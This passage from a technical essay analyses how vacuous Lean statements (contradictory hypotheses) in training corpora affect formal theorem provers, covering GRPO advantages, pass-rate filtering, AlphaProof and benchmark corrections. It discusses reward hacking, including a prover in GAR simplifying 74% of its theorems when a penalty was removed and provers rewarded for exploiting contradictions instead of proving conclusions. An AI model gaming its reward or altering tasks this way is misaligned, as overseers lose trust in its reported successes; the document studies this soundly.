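Lin and colleagues trained each new prover from the same base model, not from the previous prover. If they had deleted vacuous statements between rounds, the next prover would not have trained on proofs of those statements. It might still have picked up some habits indirectly, because the previous prover wrote many of the remaining proofs. In reinforcement learning, every update starts from the model the last update produced, so deleting a statement later does not undo what the prover learned from it.

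Pipelines that translate each problem several times have more chances to produce a contradiction. If each translation independently has a 3% chance of being vacuous, a problem with two translations has a 6% chance of having at least one vacuous version. That chance rises to 22% with eight translations and to 91% with 80, which is roughly the average in AlphaProof's corpus. Translators tend to repeat their mistakes, so fewer problems would be affected in practice, but some of those would have many vacuous versions.

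This could affect a pipeline like the one in *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, which searches for proofs of different translations of the same problem to make success more likely. For a hard problem, the translation that gets proved may be a vacuous one. The pipeline sends unproved problems to a model that breaks the theorem into lemmas. A problem proved from contradictory hypotheses would never reach that stage, so the prover would also miss the more useful exercise of working through the lemmas.

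### Why partly hidden contradictions have the most influence

Group Relative Policy Optimization, DeepSeek-Prover-V2's reinforcement learning algorithm, compares the attempts at a statement by giving each one a score called the advantage. In its usual form, this is the attempt's reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If Lean accepts m of G attempts, the advantages are

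$$A_{\text{success}} = \sqrt{\frac{G-m}{m}}, \qquad A_{\text{failure}} = -\sqrt{\frac{m}{G-m}}.$$

If all eight attempts in a group find the contradiction, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is 0 and the statement has no effect on the prover. If only one attempt finds it, its advantage is √7, or about 2.65, and each of the other seven has an advantage of about −0.38. With 32 attempts per statement, as in DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a single success has an advantage of √31, or about 5.6.

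A rare proof of a difficult, sound theorem gets the same advantage. The algorithm is supposed to reinforce rare successes strongly, and the reward is the same for a new mathematical idea as for the discovery that a hypothesis fails at 0.

A statement's total influence also depends on how many attempts succeed. When $m$ of $G$ attempts succeed, the advantages of the successful ones add up to $\sqrt{m(G-m)}$. For 32 attempts, this sum is 5.6 with one success, 16 with sixteen and 0 with thirty-two. By this measure, the contradictions that the prover finds about half the time have the most influence.

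Selecting statements by pass rate strengthens this effect. The selection rules for DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, Goedel-Prover-V2 and Leanabell-Prover-V2 all drop statements that the prover always solves, including those with obvious contradictions. Goedel-Prover-V2 keeps statements with a pass rate above 0 and at most 0.75. The table shows how often this rule would keep a vacuous statement if developers estimated its pass rate from 16 attempts.

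| Chance that one attempt finds the contradiction | Chance that the window keeps the statement |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 10% | 81% |
| 1% | 15% |

Selection can therefore either remove vacuous statements or concentrate them. In a hypothetical corpus of 1,000 statements, 30 are vacuous, and the prover always solves 20 of these and sometimes solves the other 10. Of the other 970 statements, it always solves 300, sometimes solves 70 and never solves 600. If developers keep only the statements that the prover sometimes solves, 10 of the 80 they keep are vacuous, which raises the vacuous share from 3% to 12.5%. If the prover had always solved all 30 vacuous statements, the same selection would have removed them all.

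As training continues, the prover gets better at finding a particular kind of contradiction. Statements of that kind then approach a 100% pass rate and stop influencing the prover, but the prover keeps the skill. If the developers select statements again with the improved prover, the next set will contain contradictions that the earlier prover could not find. Repeated selection could therefore train the prover to find progressively harder contradictions, although nobody seems to have tested this.

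A selected set is small enough to check thoroughly. Each of the 4,500 theorems selected for DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 could be tested with 1,000 attempts to prove False from its hypotheses. Checking those attempts would take about 12,500 processor-hours, less than a sixth of the checking time in one Goedel-Prover training round.

Hubert and colleagues gave AlphaProof a reward of −1 for every tactic, to encourage short proofs. When a proof splits into separate goals, only the longest branch counts. A two-tactic proof from contradictory hypotheses thus totals −2, while a proof that establishes the conclusion in 20 consecutive tactics totals −20. A binary reward would score both proofs equally, but AlphaProof's reward should train it to use the contradiction even if it is capable of the longer proof.

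### How corrections changed benchmark scores

Ammanamanchi and colleagues measured how defective statements affect benchmark scores. From four datasets, they chose 20 problems that their checkers had proved defective, corrected them by hand, and ran two provers on both versions. All 20 originals were unprovable, so neither prover solved any. After the corrections, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved 3 and Kimina-Prover-8B solved 2.

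These defects had lowered the provers' scores. None of the 20 original statements can have had a known proof of `False` from its hypotheses, because that proof would have made the statement provable. The sample is also small, and 3 successes in 20 are compatible with a true pass rate from about 3% to 38%. The effect on a whole benchmark may be slight. FormalMATH's 55 certified counterexamples make up 1% of its problems, so a prover that solved 15% of them after correction would gain only about 0.15 percentage points.

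The opposite effect appeared in ProofNet. Some of its statements are weaker than the original exercises, and a later version, ProofNet#, repairs them. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that the repairs lowered the pass rates of the provers they tested, so the unrepaired statements had inflated the scores. However, a weakened statement such as the Sylow exercise can have consistent hypotheses, and neither comparison isolates the effect of contradictory hypotheses.

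Ammanamanchi and colleagues point out that inflation and deflation can partly cancel within one benchmark. The same could happen in a training corpus. Suppose 20% of the non-vacuous statements are false, and the prover proves 37.5% of the true ones. Its pass rate on all non-vacuous statements is then 30%. If vacuous statements make up 3% of the corpus and the prover proves 90% of them, its overall pass rate is 31.8%. This is still below its 37.5% success rate on true, non-vacuous statements, so the inflation is not visible in the overall rate.

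False and vacuous statements can offset each other in the overall pass rate, but they affect training differently. Every attempt to prove a false statement fails, so expert iteration gets no proofs to add to the training data, and group-normalized rewards are all 0. A vacuous statement can produce accepted proofs and positive advantages. An accurate overall pass rate would therefore be no evidence that the training data are clean.

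### The disagreement over unfaithful statements

Developers disagree about whether to train on statements that do not match their source. Xin and colleagues discarded statements that failed the False test because contradictory hypotheses make a conclusion "meaningless in mathematics". The LongCat team discards any statement that a language model judges inconsistent with the informal problem.

Hubert and colleagues took the opposite view for AlphaProof, arguing that every translated statement is a useful training instance "regardless of its fidelity to the original natural-language problem", because AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove it. Taken literally, this claim includes vacuous statements. The training system chose at random whether to attempt a proof or a disproof, and the network learned from successful proofs and disproofs.

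This disagreement depends on what the reward is supposed to measure. *FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) describes rewards from a proof checker as "cheap, scalable, and perfectly accurate" and free of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the intended task. That description is right if the task is to prove the formal statement. But if the task is to solve the informal problem, a proof from contradictory hypotheses is clearly reward hacking, even though Lean checked the proof correctly.

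#### What a proof can teach

Whether a proof from contradictory hypotheses harms a prover depends partly on the prover's input. LongCat's prover receives the informal problem along with the Lean statement, so a vacuous example would teach it to answer an olympiad problem with a proof that never addresses the problem. AlphaProof's network receives only Lean's current hypotheses and goals, so it cannot learn to associate informal problems with such proofs. The argument for keeping vacuous statements in the training data is therefore stronger for AlphaProof.

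Even a prover that sees only Lean code could learn to misuse a tactic from vacuous statements. The tactic `linarith` proves an inequality by assuming the opposite and looking for a contradiction with the hypotheses. If the hypotheses already contradict each other, it may succeed no matter how hard the inequality is. The prover then earns the reward even if it called `linarith` only to prove the conclusion, without checking whether the hypotheses were contradictory. This may make it more likely to try `linarith` on similar inequalities that the tactic cannot prove.

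The main argument for keeping these proofs is that finding contradictions is a real mathematical skill. Proofs of sound theorems often need it to rule out impossible cases.

```lean
theorem one_of_two (x : ℝ) (h₁ : x = 1 ∨ x = 5) (h₂ : x < 3) : x = 1 := by
  rcases h₁ with h | h
  · exact h
  · exfalso
    linarith
```

The tactic `rcases` splits the proof into the cases x = 1 and x = 5. In the second case the hypotheses are contradictory, because 5 is not less than 3, and the prover closes the goal with the same two tactics that proved the toy theorem 2 + 2 = 5. The theorem as a whole is not vacuous, since x = 1 satisfies both hypotheses.

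This example supports the view that the skill is useful, but it also weakens the case for training on vacuous statements. Ordinary theorems already give a prover practice with contradictory cases, and they show when a contradiction is relevant. In `one_of_two`, a prover that tried `exfalso` before splitting the cases would fail, because the original hypotheses are consistent. Supporters of keeping vacuous statements would have to show that these statements teach something that case analysis and proofs by contradiction do not.

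They may do so for unusual contradictions. To exploit the mistranslated problem about periodic words, a prover has to think of trying N' = 0. Checking boundary cases like this is useful in real proofs, and a clean corpus might give provers fewer chances to practise it.

#### Whether provers would hunt for contradictions

The main argument for discarding vacuous statements is that rewarding their proofs could teach a prover to look for defects instead of solving problems. Suppose that in each attempt the prover either works on the conclusion or looks for a contradiction in the hypotheses. If 3% of statements are vacuous and looking for a contradiction succeeds on 90% of them, that strategy earns a reward in 2.7% of attempts. It is better than working on the conclusion only for statements that the prover would otherwise prove in fewer than 2.7% of its attempts.

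So the incentive to search for contradictions is weak in an easy corpus and stronger in a hard one. It would also be stronger if the prover could recognize suspicious statements, because it could then search only where contradictions were likely. One sign would be a hypothesis that begins with "for all" when the problem seems to be about a single number.

On a benchmark of sound statements, looking for a contradiction in the hypotheses never produces a proof. If a prover used 5% of its attempts this way, a single-attempt pass rate of 30% would fall to 28.5%. The loss would be harder to see with many attempts per problem. For a theorem that the prover solves in 5% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in 32 would fall from 80.6% to 78.9%.

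There is some evidence that provers adopt shortcuts when training rewards them. *GAR* (2025) describes a training method in which one model creates problems for a prover, which can revise its failed attempts. When the researchers removed a penalty for altering the theorem, the prover increasingly used its revisions to simplify the statement. By the fourth training step, it had altered 74% of the statements at least once. With the penalty, the rate stayed below 40%.

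*GAR* treats the 74% as a clear sign of reward hacking. The comparison shows that a prover can move toward easier tasks within a few training steps, and that a penalty reduces this shift but doesn't eliminate it. But changing a theorem differs from exploiting a contradiction already in the statement, and is easier for a pipeline to detect.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues predict that provers trained by reinforcement learning "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward". Their evidence is the handful of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proofs that triggered the `apply?` bug. Those proofs do not show that reinforcement learning made the prover trigger the bug more often, which would require comparing the prover before and after training.

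#### What AlphaProof's results show

AlphaProof is the best evidence that a prover trained on many unfaithful statements can still be strong. As training progressed, AlphaProof proved or disproved a growing share of its 80 million statements, which came from about 1 million problems. Vacuous statements would count as proved, so that share may be inflated.

AlphaProof also improved steadily on three benchmarks that it had not trained on, so vacuous statements in its training corpus could not have inflated these scores directly. People had formalized all the benchmark problems by hand, and the team used a corrected version of one benchmark, miniF2F. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, working from statements that experts had written in Lean.

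These results show that unfaithful training data need not ruin a prover, but they don't show that vacuous statements helped. AlphaProof might have done equally well or better without them. Its improvement came from the whole corpus, including many faithful statements, and from about 80,000 days of processor time on Google's machine-learning chips.

One part of the olympiad result supports training on false statements. Several problems asked contestants to find an answer and prove it. A language model suggested hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly refuted most of the wrong ones. Practice at disproving mistranslated statements prepares a prover well for refuting wrong answers, but a vacuous statement cannot provide that practice because it has no counterexample.

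### The closest training experiments

No published experiment seems to have compared the same prover trained with and without vacuous statements, so the evidence in the dispute comes from experiments on other properties of the training data.

Xin and colleagues evaluated their quality grades but not their False test. They trained one model on proofs of statements graded "above average" or better, and another on an equal amount of data from statements graded "fair" or "poor". They then gave each model 128 attempts at every problem in miniF2F.

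| Training data | Validation problems solved | Test problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| None (the base model) | 25.4% | 27.5% |
| Low grades | 41.4% | 38.1% |
| High grades | 48.8% | 42.6% |

The prover trained on the better statements solved 11 more test problems, or 4.5 percentage points, than the one trained on the low-grade statements. But training on the low-grade statements, whose proofs Lean had also accepted, still raised the score 10.6 points above the base model's. This suggests that a prover can learn something useful from a valid proof even if the statement is of little interest.

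The same may not apply to vacuous statements, because a proof of a simple theorem still has to establish the conclusion, whereas a proof from contradictory hypotheses can ignore it. The comparison also does not show how many vacuous statements either dataset contained.

Another of their experiments suggests that developers can discard some of a large corpus with little effect on the prover's scores. When they increased the number of training proofs from 1 million to about 8 million, the test score rose from 38.1% to 40.2%, and the validation score from 39.3% to 42.6%. If scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of the number of proofs, removing a random 8.5% of the 8 million would lower each score by only about 0.1 points. Discarding vacuous proofs would lower the scores more than this only if the prover learned more from them than from average proofs.

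This also affects how strict a filter should be. Mei and Douglas, who are building a reference library, made their checks strict because they would rather flag a correct statement than miss an incorrect one. The same preference makes sense for a large training corpus, where losing a few sound statements has little effect, but less so for a rare topic with only a few hundred statements, or for non-existence theorems, which a strict False test could remove almost entirely.

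### Keeping the proof but changing the statement

If a vacuous proof is goal-independent, developers can keep it and change the theorem's conclusion to `False`, rather than discard the proof or treat it as a normal success. The new theorem states that its hypotheses are contradictory. The prover still gets practice finding contradictions, but the training example no longer pairs the proof with a conclusion it does not address.

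Training on these relabeled examples could improve the False test, because the test depends on the prover's ability to find contradictions. Xin and colleagues describe adding proofs of theorems and of negated theorems to DeepSeek-Prover's training data, but do not mention adding the proofs of `False` that the test produced. A pipeline that added them should exclude them from the reported pass rate. It should also limit their number, because the prover might otherwise still learn to try `exfalso` too often.

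Defects that provers exploit can also help people correct a corpus. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recount how Harmonic's Aristotle solved Problem 124 in a collection of Paul Erdős's problems. The formal statement was weaker than Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof. They report that such systems have also uncovered other errors in the collection, including vacuous hypotheses. This worked because people examined the result, but a pipeline with hundreds of thousands of training proofs would need an automatic check, such as recompilation, to pick out the ones worth reading.

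The prover itself may not be able to do this job. For *FormalRewardBench*, Ulusan and colleagues asked language models to identify the correct proof in each of 250 pairs of one correct and one incorrect proof. A model got credit for a pair only if it chose correctly with the proofs in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 59.8%, while the best specialized prover, Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, scored 24.4% and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B scored 9.4%. Ulusan and colleagues conclude that these provers learn to write proofs without learning to assess them.

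Their benchmark does not include proofs from contradictory hypotheses. Lean accepts such proofs, so they would be on the "correct" side of a pair, and a reward model trained to imitate Lean's verdicts would reward them. Teaching a model to penalize them would require labels from another source, such as a successful False test or an expert's judgment that the statement is unfaithful.

An experiment on the dispute would need at least three versions of a training set, all the same size: one without vacuous statements, one with vacuous statements and their original conclusions, and one with those conclusions changed to `False`. If only 3% of the statements were vacuous, the effect might be too small to detect on miniF2F's 244 test problems. In *GAR*'s evaluation, the full method raised the base model's score from 77.87% to 80.33%, a gain of six problems. Researchers could use a larger test set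 and try higher shares of vacuous statements, such as 10% and 30%, to see whether the effect grows. Besides pass rates on sound theorems, they could record how often each prover tries to derive `False` from consistent hypotheses, which would show directly whether it had learned to look for contradictions.
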